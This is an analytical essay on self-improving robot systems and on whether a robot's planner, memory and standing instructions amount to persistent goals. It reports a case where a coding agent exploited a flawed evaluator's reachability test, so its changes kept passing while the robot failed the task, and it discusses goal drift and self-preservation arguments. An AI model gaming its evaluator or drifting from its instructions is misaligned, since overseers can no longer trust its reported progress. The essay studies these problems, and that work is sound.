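To plug something in, a robot has to grip the plug in a way that still works several steps later. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrace*, had GPT-6 Astra learn such tasks on a real Franka arm, without demonstrations or any change to the model's weights:

1. One copy of the model attempts the task, choosing about a second of movement at a time.
2. After the attempt, a second copy reviews the images, commands and measured positions. It looks for the decision that caused the failure, which may be an earlier step that appeared to succeed.
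3. It proposes a correction that specifies the problem, what to adjust and by how much.
4. The first copy tries again, and the second compares the two attempts stage by stage to judge whether the correction helped.
5. Corrections that helped go into a written skill, and those that didn't go in as warnings. If a correction helped only partly, the model keeps it and changes the amount.

In one run, the arm gripped, lifted and rotated the plug, but the wrist camera then hung lower than the prongs and would have hit something. The model traced this to the grip and proposed tilting the gripper by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) beforehand. That helped but wasn't enough. On the third attempt, it tilted the gripper by 0.9 radians, and the plug went in.

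Astra wrote the skills at its high reasoning setting. Yu and colleagues then gave them to other configurations, with ten trials for each figure:

| Model | Pouring a ball from a scoop, without and with the skill | Inserting a plug, without and with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0%, 100% | 0%, 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 10%, 70% | 0%, 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 30%, 80% | 0%, 60% |

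A different model could use the skills, so what the robot had learned was stored in the text. The skills also helped after the researchers moved the objects and added distractors, though less reliably.

How quickly Astra learned is harder to judge. It succeeded within five attempts in 90% of learning runs on each task, but some of those successes could have been luck. Without learning, it succeeded 20% of the time at pouring and 10% at the plug. At those rates, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 67% and 41% of the time, or 54% on average. A simpler version of the system, which reviewed its failures but did not trace them to earlier steps or refine corrections gradually, averaged 55%. That version may have gained little beyond the extra tries, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the full system's 90%.

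Reviewing failures doesn't always help. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra wrote code to grasp a toy with a dexterous robot hand. The code still failed after Astra had summarized its failures and a person had given it a hint, while grasp scripts written by people worked every time. A lesson could also become wrong when the hardware changes. The 0.9-radian tilt suits an arm with its camera in a particular place and might not suit one with a new camera mount.

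### A library of programs

A robot can also keep code. The best-known forerunner is Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that set itself tasks and stored the programs that worked to reuse them later. RAX, the system in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), turns a robot's successful exploration into reusable programs for perception, planning and control. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) describes a robot that presses a lift button using both records of earlier successes and control routines that Astra can reuse.

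The most instructive case is a failure. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, ran a simulated kitchen robot through 123 rounds of improvement over several weeks. Its main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. Each round went like this:

1. The robot runs a program that calls skills, such as finding an object or grasping it.
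2. An evaluator with access to the simulator's true state judges every step and gives a short diagnosis, such as "no grasp contact".
3. A coding agent reads the diagnosis, looks at camera images of the failure and rewrites a skill. If it concludes that the robot lacks some ability, it can ask another agent to find and install a suitable model.
4. The system replays the recorded failure with the new code.
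5. It compares the old and new code on fresh scenes and on a task that the coding agent never sees.
6. Changes that pass go into the robot's library for the next round.

People could repair the evaluator, the tests and the memory, but not write skills.

The method worked early on. The condiments started out of view, and once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. By round 16 the robot was searching for objects it couldn't see. Later changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

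One obstacle was the phrase "the top shelf", because the robot's vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The coding agent could understand pictures of the shelves, but it could pass that understanding to the robot only through code, so it wrote geometric rules. The skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds and still failed. A small vision-language model identified the shelf correctly in all four recorded views that Wang tried.

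Long tasks also hide improvements to their later steps. If p_j is the chance that step j succeeds once the robot reaches it, improving that step changes the success of the whole task by

ΔS = (chance of reaching step j) × Δp_j × (chance of finishing after step j)

If the robot reaches a grasp in 10% of runs and completes the remaining steps after 20% of successful grasps, raising the grasp's success rate from 50% to 80% adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall success rate. The robot also reaches the grasp too rarely to produce much evidence about it. Over half of the fridge runs in the later rounds failed at the first step, and nearly all the accepted changes were to perception.

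The evaluator and the memory also had faults. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the arm's base. The agent's code came to park the robot so that the object lay at the edge of that sphere, often to within a millimetre, and the arm then could not reach it. The memory recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts when nobody had tried them, which made the agent less likely to ask again. People made 113 repairs to this surrounding machinery, about two for each of the agent's accepted changes.

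Wang describes the work as one long experiment, not a controlled study, so it can't show how much each problem mattered. It does show that a system's changes can keep passing their tests for weeks while the robot gets no closer to completing its main task. The problem was milder in *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark, where experience with basic tasks substantially helped agents with harder ones they had not seen, but more experience did not consistently help more.

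### When should a system keep a change?

Some systems rewrite the harness. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) used one coding agent to control a simulated arm and another to revise the first agent's prompts, tools and rules. The second agent read full records of a batch of runs, identified a general cause of failure and made one change. The arm then repeated the same batch with the revised harness.

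The harness got worse when the system accepted every revision. With 100 runs per round, success rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round, then fell to 38% by the tenth. With five runs per round, success fell from 40% to zero. Revisions that had scored well by luck stayed in, and later revisions built on them.

Wei and colleagues then added an adoption rule, which they call "Champion-Challenger". The new harness replaces the old one only if it succeeds in strictly more of the same cases. In notation, with H_t as the current harness, H′ as the revision and s as the number of successes:

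H_{t+1} = H′ if s(H′) > s(H_t), otherwise H_t

Over 30 rounds of 100 runs, the system accepted eight revisions. Success on tasks it had never used for revision rose from 51% to 67%. Even with the rule, small batches gave misleading results, as when one harness succeeded in seven of its ten practice cases but only 54% of the time on new tasks.

The rule only roughly separates good revisions from bad ones. Wei and colleagues tested 20 revised harnesses, from batches of all sizes, on new tasks. The accepted ones averaged 54.0% and the rejected ones 50.9%, so most of the benefit may come from being able to return to the old version after a bad change. In a separate kitchen test, a harness revised with GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 37% to 83%, though on the same cases that the system had practised on. This suggests that these changes, like the written skills in *ReTrace*, can remain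 useful with a different model from the one that helped produce them.

### Changing the policy's weights

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the motor policy on the robot's own successes. The system has two loops. In the loop that runs while the robot works, a planner picks a subtask and a skill, a network based on π0.5 carries out the subtask, and a critic judges from images whether to continue, retry or replan. The skills share most of the network, but each has its own part for producing movements.

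The other loop runs after the work is over:

1. A model that can process video cuts each recording into clips and describes what the robot does in each.
2. A second model checks whether the clip matches its description, and sends back those that don't.
3. A language model assigns each clip to a skill in the library, such as "pick".
4. The software trains that skill's network to imitate the accepted clips.

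On a real two-armed robot, average success across four tasks rose from 32.5% to 40% and then 57.5% over two rounds of retraining, each with about 20 recordings per task. The tasks were putting three kinds of rubbish in a bin and pouring particles into a cup. In simulation, success rose from 18.75% in the first round to 27.5% in the third, then stayed between 25% and 27.5% for three more rounds. Liu and colleagues also report a larger rise, from 7.5%, but that starting figure is for π0.5 alone, so part of the rise comes from adding the planner, the critic and separate skills.

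A robot that learns by imitating its own work can copy only what it has already managed to do. Reinforcement learning can also use failures, by making actions that led to bad outcomes less likely. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites two projects that apply reinforcement learning to VLAs: π*0.6, from Physical Intelligence, and *Learning While Deploying*, which pools experience from a fleet.

### Who decides what counts as better?

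Each of these systems improves by some measure, and people set it:

| System | What changes | What counts as success | Who set the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReTrace* | Written skill | For example, the plug's pins are fully in the socket | The researchers |
| Wang's kitchen robot | Programs | The evaluator's verdicts and the later tests | People, who kept repairing it |
| *Scale and Selection* | Prompts, tools and rules | The simulator detects that the task is complete | The benchmarks' designers |
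| *MobiAgent* | Motor policy's weights | A model judges that a clip matches its description | The researchers, through the model's instructions |

MobiAgent leaves the most to models' judgement, since one model describes what happened and another decides whether the description is right. People still chose the tasks and the standard for accepting a clip. In Wang's study, the agent could rewrite nearly everything except the measure of its performance, and it optimized for that measure where it differed from the task.

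When a robot stores what it learns as text or programs, learning mostly doesn't change its goals. A skill for inserting a plug describes how to hold it, but gives the robot no reason to pick it up unless someone asks for the plug to be inserted. A person can also read the file to check this.

A policy's weights can store what to do as well as how to do it. After improving their harness, Wei and colleagues let Astra direct a VLA through many simulated kitchen tasks, then trained the VLA on the recordings. Its success rate without Astra or the harness rose from 32.1% to 45.3% on unfamiliar combinations of skills but barely changed on familiar tasks. They conclude that the policy had learned the planner's choices of object and ways of dividing up a task. These choices still served an instruction, but before the training they had existed only in the planner's decisions during each run.

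### Could a robot learn a lasting inclination?

The instruction for an episode disappears when the task ends, but changes to the robot's weights remain. A robot could therefore acquire a lasting inclination from a long series of tasks, even if every task ended properly and no one gave it a standing instruction.

Suppose a robot does many different chores and happens to tidy the table afterwards in 20% of them. Nobody asked for this, but the model that checks the recordings is swayed by a neat scene, so it accepts 90% of the tidy runs and 60% of the others. If each round of training reproduces the mix of accepted runs, the odds of tidying grow by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

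odds after n rounds = initial odds × (0.9 / 0.6)^n

The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.9 after five rounds, so the robot now tidies after 65% of its chores. Its inclination to tidy grew even though every task ended and no instruction asked for tidying. Real training would probably change the robot more slowly. Wei and colleagues, for example, mix the original demonstrations back in, which would keep the robot closer to its old behaviour.

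A robot that learns from its own work might still acquire only a habit, like putting a bowl on a plate when given an empty instruction. These teams tested whether robots got better at tasks people had chosen, not whether learning had given them a lasting goal.

An experimenter could test for such a goal by saving the robot's weights before and after several rounds of learning, then running both versions with empty memories and the same harness. Each version would get an empty instruction, then unrelated chores, in rooms that were sometimes tidy and sometimes not. If only the later version tidied up, and it adapted its methods to the circumstances, the goal would have come from the robot's own work and would be in its weights.

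## Do the loop and the memory give the robot goals of its own?

Training might one day give a robot a lasting goal, but today's robots mostly receive their goals as written text. Two people can agree on how such a robot is built and what its files contain, and still disagree about whether it has goals.

On the services reading, a robot is a collection of parts that each do a short job:

1. The motor policy keeps nothing from one episode to the next.
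2. The planner's goal arrives as text, and the system drops it when the task ends.
3. The robot's memory stores facts rather than aims.
4. So no goal of the robot's persists.

On the agent reading, the parts matter less than what they do together:

1. The thing to judge is the whole robot, including its planner, harness and files.
2. The whole robot holds an objective through setbacks, restarts and changes of subtask.
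3. Anything that does this has a persistent goal, whatever its parts lack.
4. So the robot has persistent goals.

"Goals of its own" can mean goals that the robot keeps or goals that it came up with. Cohen and Levesque's definition covers only the first sense. Willie could have had a persistent goal of fetching the beer even though his owner asked for it, much as a night porter has a goal of locking up because the manager asked. The fact that a person supplied the goal is therefore no objection to interpreting the robot as an agent.

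### A robot as a set of services

The services reading comes from a debate about much more capable machines. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could be a large set of services, each delivering a bounded result in a bounded time, rather than the single agent with far-reaching goals that many researchers pictured. Google's translation system, for instance, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. Making it more intelligent would improve the translation without giving it plans for the future.

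An animal has to exist continuously, but software can start on demand, do one job and stop. Drexler argues that running the services also consists of bounded jobs, such as asking users what they want, choosing a system to provide it and checking the quality.

Drexler's later essay *The Resource Frame* (2025, revised January 2026) calls the normal behaviour of such systems "responsive agency". They apply intelligence when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. They may also need lasting knowledge, but Drexler distinguishes this from a lasting self. In a fleet that pools its experience, every robot can benefit from what one robot learned, even after that robot has been scrapped.

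This describes π0.5 under Pigey's control very well. But Drexler mainly claims that people *can* build capable systems this way, and says it is enough to show that some designs stay bounded. The essay also lists design choices that create "persistent goal-maintenance" as one way software could come to pursue goals. A file of standing instructions, with a loop that keeps reading it, looks like such a choice. So Drexler's model can't settle whether a particular robot has persistent goals, and its premises need checking against the robots themselves.

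### Can a goal outlast a series of short tasks?

The motor policy keeps little or nothing between episodes unless engineers retrain it, but it is only one part of the robot. Richard Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one. The lobes together would still make up an agent with all the usual dangers.

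Ngo argues that Drexler's model depends on each service doing a specific, known task. Pigey meets that condition because its policy receives a subgoal anyone can read, such as "put the red cup on the plate". It is less clear that Helix does, because its upper network passes down a hidden vector. Ngo also expects parts that learn how to communicate to outperform parts whose roles people have specified. If that happens in robotics, the view of a robot as a set of services will fit future robots less well than it fits Pigey.

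Drexler also objects to treating a set of parts as one agent because a person can address the parts separately. Galanti and colleagues did this when they gave π0.5 the full request without the planner. The owner of a finished household robot probably couldn't, since the product would offer only one voice to talk to. Drexler was also thinking partly of services that compete with or criticise one another. A planner and the policy it directs don't compete in that way, so there is less reason to treat them as separate.

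In most robotics experiments, the system drops its goal when the task ends. In the tests of MessyMem, for example, Banwasi and colleagues issued each task only after the previous one had succeeded or failed. But a robot given a standing instruction, such as "keep the counter clear", keeps its goal after each round of clearing.

A defender of the services reading can reply that each round of clearing is still a bounded job, and that the lasting purpose belongs to the family. The first point is right. But in making the second, the defender accepts that a goal persists and disputes only whose it is.

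Ngo doubts that an overseer in charge of many services could be a bounded service, because it would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer by dividing the overseer into bounded services too, which would leave the two disagreeing about how well such a system could compete.

Robots with standing instructions suggest that both could be partly right. The planner's episodes can last a few minutes each, while a file carries the purpose from one to the next. No single call to the model has a long horizon, as Drexler would expect, yet the robot's behaviour follows a plan that lasts for months. This is easy for a counter, but managing a household's breakfasts would be a harder test because the planner would have to write down everything the next day's planner would need.

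### When does a fact become an aim?

The distinction between facts and aims is less clear than it sounds. In one of Pigey's tests, the robot memorises an arrangement of objects, looks away while they are shuffled, and then puts everything back. The stored arrangement is a fact about the past, but it also defines the robot's goal because the robot has been instructed to restore it.

The user profiles that Wang and colleagues built into CarryOn go further. A vegetarian's stored preference rules out meat whenever that user asks for food, and Bratman expected intentions to filter options in this way. The preference applies across conversations and rooms until the user retracts it.

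CarryOn's profile stores commitments about how to act, so it is too simple to say that its memory stores facts rather than aims. But the profile does only part of what an intention does, because it contains no task to begin, such as starting a meal. A robot's memory would plainly store an aim if it contained "water the plants every Friday" and the harness acted on that entry.

So the services argument works for a robot like Pigey, which has one instruction and a record that lasts one trial. The argument's second and third premises can both fail for a robot with a standing instruction.

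### Where does the robot end?

The argument that the robot is an agent starts by treating the planner, its memory and its outer loop as one system. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* does the same when it defines the deciding layer as a foundation model together with its harness. This makes practical sense, because nobody could predict what a robot will do next week from the planner's weights alone if the week's tasks are stored in a file.

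It is hard to decide what counts as part of the robot. If its files count, it is unclear whether a server in another city or the family's shared calendar does too. A warehouse robot has a lasting objective if its dispatch software counts as part of it, but otherwise it just has a delivery to make. A boundary that included the owner would be too wide, since it would give persistent goals to every robot and even to a hammer.

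One reasonable rule is to count as part of the robot whatever it consults and updates in its own work, and to leave out whatever only sends it orders. By that rule, a household robot's rule file is part of the robot and the dispatch software isn't. But the paper notes that a strategy such as looking in the drawer before the cabinet may transfer to a different body. If a family copied its rules to a new robot and scrapped the old one, the new robot would still keep the counter clear, so the goal would outlast the robot that had it. Drexler's separation of lasting knowledge from a lasting self seems to describe this case better than the agent reading does.

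### How well do robots hold on to an objective?

There is good evidence that Pigey responds to setbacks by trying new means to the same end. If it picks up the wrong object, the planner's instructions are to return it to the table, never to the destination, and try again for the right one. If a container holds things that don't belong there, the planner has them removed first.

CarryOn handles a dropped object in a similar way. A model that watches the camera images judges whether the subtask is still running, has succeeded or has failed. After a failure, the software does the following:

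1. It suspends the VLA and moves the arm to a position with a better view.
2. It locates the object again, grasps it and lifts it.
3. It checks the gap between the fingers to confirm that the gripper holds something.
4. It carries the object close to its destination and checks the grip again.
5. It gives control back to the VLA, with the original instruction.

Motor policies on their own are bad at continuing a task after a disruption. In simulation, Wang and colleagues moved an object 12 centimetres after a frozen policy had grasped it, and the policy finished the task in only 26 of 200 trials. CarryOn keeps the objective in the harness, so it persists even while the policy is switched off.

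There is less evidence about restarts, though the STRANDS robots did return to their schedules after charging. Pigey's record lasts for one trial. CarryOn keeps its profiles between conversations, but a profile alone can't let the robot resume a half-finished meal.

Pigey also stops when it runs out of tool calls, whether or not the planner believes that the task is done or impossible. The definition of a persistent goal doesn't allow this. Nothing resumes the task afterwards, which weakens the argument that the harness only interrupted an agent that hadn't given up, as sleep interrupts a person. Pigey therefore provides evidence only about objectives that last for minutes.

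### A goal that one edit can delete

Even if a robot had held the objective "keep the counter clear" for a year, it would stop clearing the counter once someone deleted that line from its rule file. It wouldn't do what a person who cares about a tidy counter might do, such as resist the edit, ask about the missing line, or extend the goal by suggesting a tray for the cups that people keep leaving there.

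However, the definition doesn't require a robot to defend its goals, and a well-designed robot shouldn't. If the owner deletes the rule on purpose and the robot stops clearing the counter, it has behaved as Willie's owner wanted Willie to behave.

An accidental deletion is more revealing. A person's intentions are connected, so extra food in the fridge would probably remind someone who had forgotten about a dinner party. A robot whose goal is stored as one isolated line has no such connections. But if a robot managed breakfast, deleting the main rule might still leave a shopping list and a note about school days, and a capable planner could ask whether breakfast was still wanted. We would then have better reason to say that the goal belonged to the robot as a whole, because no single record contained it.

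Other behaviour can also easily look like a defence of the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with long-term aims would tend to preserve themselves and keep their goals unchanged, since both help them succeed. Drexler replies that systems of services can show the same tendencies without any agent planning them. He calls these "tropisms", after the way a plant leans towards light. For example, a self-driving car avoids destroying itself because a car that crashed would provide poor service.

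Recharging is also not evidence that a robot values its goal. Driving to the charger when the battery is low helps the robot clear the counter tomorrow, but it would charge in the same way if it had no task tomorrow. A password on the rule file isn't evidence either, because the same password that protects the goal from tampering lets the owner change the goal.

The missing extension is a more serious problem for the view that the robot is an agent. A robot that clears the counter whenever a trigger fires has a goal under the definition, but it does very little reasoning about how to achieve it. This puts it somewhere between a thermostat and a person. The word "goal" becomes more useful as the robot finds more ways to reach the same result.

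### Will people want robots that act without asking?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, argues that systems designed only to give advice will lose out to systems that act. It answers a proposal to make AI safe by denying it any means of affecting the outside world, "such as robotic arms". In the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal, which the essay quotes, tools and agents both calculate the best action, but a tool only displays it while an agent carries it out.

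By that standard, nearly every robot is already an agent, including the simplest vacuum cleaner. But the distinction is about who acts, which is a separate question from whether anything lasts between episodes to make the robot a persistent agent. Gwern's reasons still matter here because they also apply to the step from single requests to standing instructions.

One reason is that requesting and checking chores takes the owner's time. If a person's part in a job takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/f times faster. Suppose the owner takes one minute to request a chore and check the result, and the robot takes nine minutes to do it. Even an infinitely fast robot would make the whole job only ten times faster. At 30 chores a day, the owner would also spend half an hour requesting and checking. A standing instruction removes most of that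 half-hour.

AutoRT is an example of this pressure, since its designers needed a system that could keep many robots busy with few people. It is also relevant to Gwern's other reason, that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. The model that proposed AutoRT's tasks never received the novelty scores. Adding them to its prompt would be an obvious improvement, and would give the fleet a lasting reason to prefer some tasks to others.

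These are reasons to expect future robots to have more lasting objectives, but they don't show that present robots have them. The pressure may not apply equally to every decision. Drexler argues that people have strong incentives to hand over fast, tactical decisions but weak ones to hand over strategy, where speed matters less and they can evaluate advice before acting. In a home, that would mean letting the robot decide when to clear the counter while the family decides which rules it follows.

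Ngo is less confident that people will keep making the strategic decisions, because there is little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The combined system may then receive an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. If this happened in robotics, the goal would more likely belong to the software that directs a fleet than to any one robot.

### Four tests on four robots

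The tests for locating a goal give more detail than either argument. In the table, "observed" means that researchers reported the result or something close to it, and "inferred" means that the result follows from the design.

| System | Replace the planner's model | Erase the memory | Withdraw the instruction | Leave the robot idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigey | Observed: seven models pursue the same requests with similar success | Inferred: it keeps the request but may repeat steps | Inferred: it continues until "Done" or its last tool call, unless someone stops the program | Inferred: nothing happens |
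| AutoRT | Inferred: trials continue, with different proposals | Observed: the planner starts each trial afresh, and the trials continue | Inferred: new trials continue until someone stops the program | Observed: it starts a task, because a program calls the model |
| MessyMem | Inferred: it pursues the same requests using the same map | Partly observed: with less memory, it pursues the same requests less successfully | Inferred: it stops if the planner receives the cancellation, and keeps its map | Inferred: it waits for a request |
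| CarryOn | Inferred: the new planner applies the same profiles | Partly observed: different profiles lead to different subtasks | Inferred: it drops a retracted preference from later plans | Inferred: it waits, and the profiles have no effect |

Only five of the 16 entries are based even partly on observation. The column on withdrawing an instruction is entirely inferred, although it matters most for safety. It would also be one of the easiest to fill in, because somebody would only have to withdraw an instruction during a trial.

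For Pigey, MessyMem and AutoRT, people supplied the text or code that contains the goal. In CarryOn, the goal comes partly from the person's request, which starts the meal, and partly from the stored profile, which helps determine what the meal will be. All the observed results can be explained without a goal in the planner's weights.

The results don't rule out a goal of the robot's own either. When Galanti and colleagues swapped the models, they measured only whether the robot did what it was asked. A model mildly inclined to do something extra would have scored the same if the extra behavior didn't interfere with the task.

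### What the planner brings with it

A planner might also have acquired dispositions in its original training, before any engineer connected it to a robot. Language models learn from text by and about people, who tidy up, finish what they start and worry about children near stoves. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". A model can reproduce such patterns when something in its context prompts them, even if nobody has asked it to.

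Motor policies learn from people too, but a recording of someone folding a towel contains little about why the towel matters. Drexler notes that robots typically learn from demonstrations at "narrowly episodic levels". They learn short habits, such as putting a bowl on a plate when given an empty instruction. If a robot inherits longer-range inclinations, they are more likely to come from the planner.

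Such an inclination would need no memory, because every call to the model uses the same weights. Suppose a planner adds unrequested tidying to one task in 50. A robot that does 50 tasks a day would then tidy unasked on about 64% of days (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and would seem to the family to like a tidy house, even if someone erased its files every night.

AutoRT offers some evidence that planners bring dispositions of this kind. In its hardest test, the model without rules proposed mostly unacceptable tasks that nobody had requested. The ASIMOV results are more reassuring, because a model without a constitution still agreed with most of the human judgements. In both cases, the model's weights contributed something that written rules had not.

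Neither result shows a persistent goal. AutoRT's model proposed a task and then played no part in pursuing it, and the ASIMOV model only gave verdicts. Drexler argues that learned patterns differ from an animal's basic drives because they depend on context and developers can change them. The written rules changed AutoRT's proposals considerably, which fits this argument. A disposition of this kind would be a habit rather than a goal unless the planner also found ways around obstacles.

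### Drifting away from the instruction

A planner's dispositions could also weaken a goal that people have given it. Researchers call this goal drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its instructions. The clearest experiments tested software agents trading stocks in a simulation, not robots, so they only show what a planner might do over a long job.

*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, found that every model it tested drifted when it faced competing objectives or had spent a long time on an intermediate goal. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could keep to its instructions for up to 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents drifted more by failing to act, for example by keeping shares that no longer fitted their goal, than by taking wrong actions.

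Drift through inaction would be hard to notice in a household robot. If a robot with a standing instruction to keep the hallway clear does nothing all afternoon, the hallway may be clear, or the planner may have stopped giving the instruction any weight. A household robot could also spend too long on an intermediate goal. If it has to empty a cupboard before putting the shopping away, it might go on to reorganise the whole kitchen while the milk gets warm.

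Those models are now old, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer agents kept to their goal well in the same kind of simulation, even under pressure to abandon it. But they could still pick up drift from the context they were given. How well a model put higher-ranked instructions ahead of lower-ranked ones was a poor predictor of whether it would resist this drift.

How engineers connect memory to a planner affects how much the planner can drift. A harness that starts every task with an empty context and a fresh copy of the instruction leaves little time for drift to build up. For example, Pigey's real trials took at most 15 tool calls. But a robot with a standing instruction also needs a record of earlier work, which each new planner will read. If yesterday's planner ignored the hallway for six hours, today's planner may conclude from the log that this is the normal way to do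 the job.

Better resistance to goal drift also has a downside. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that an agent's inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits some of the harm it could do. A planner that sticks to "keep the hallway clear" would also stick to a rule entered by mistake until someone corrected the file.
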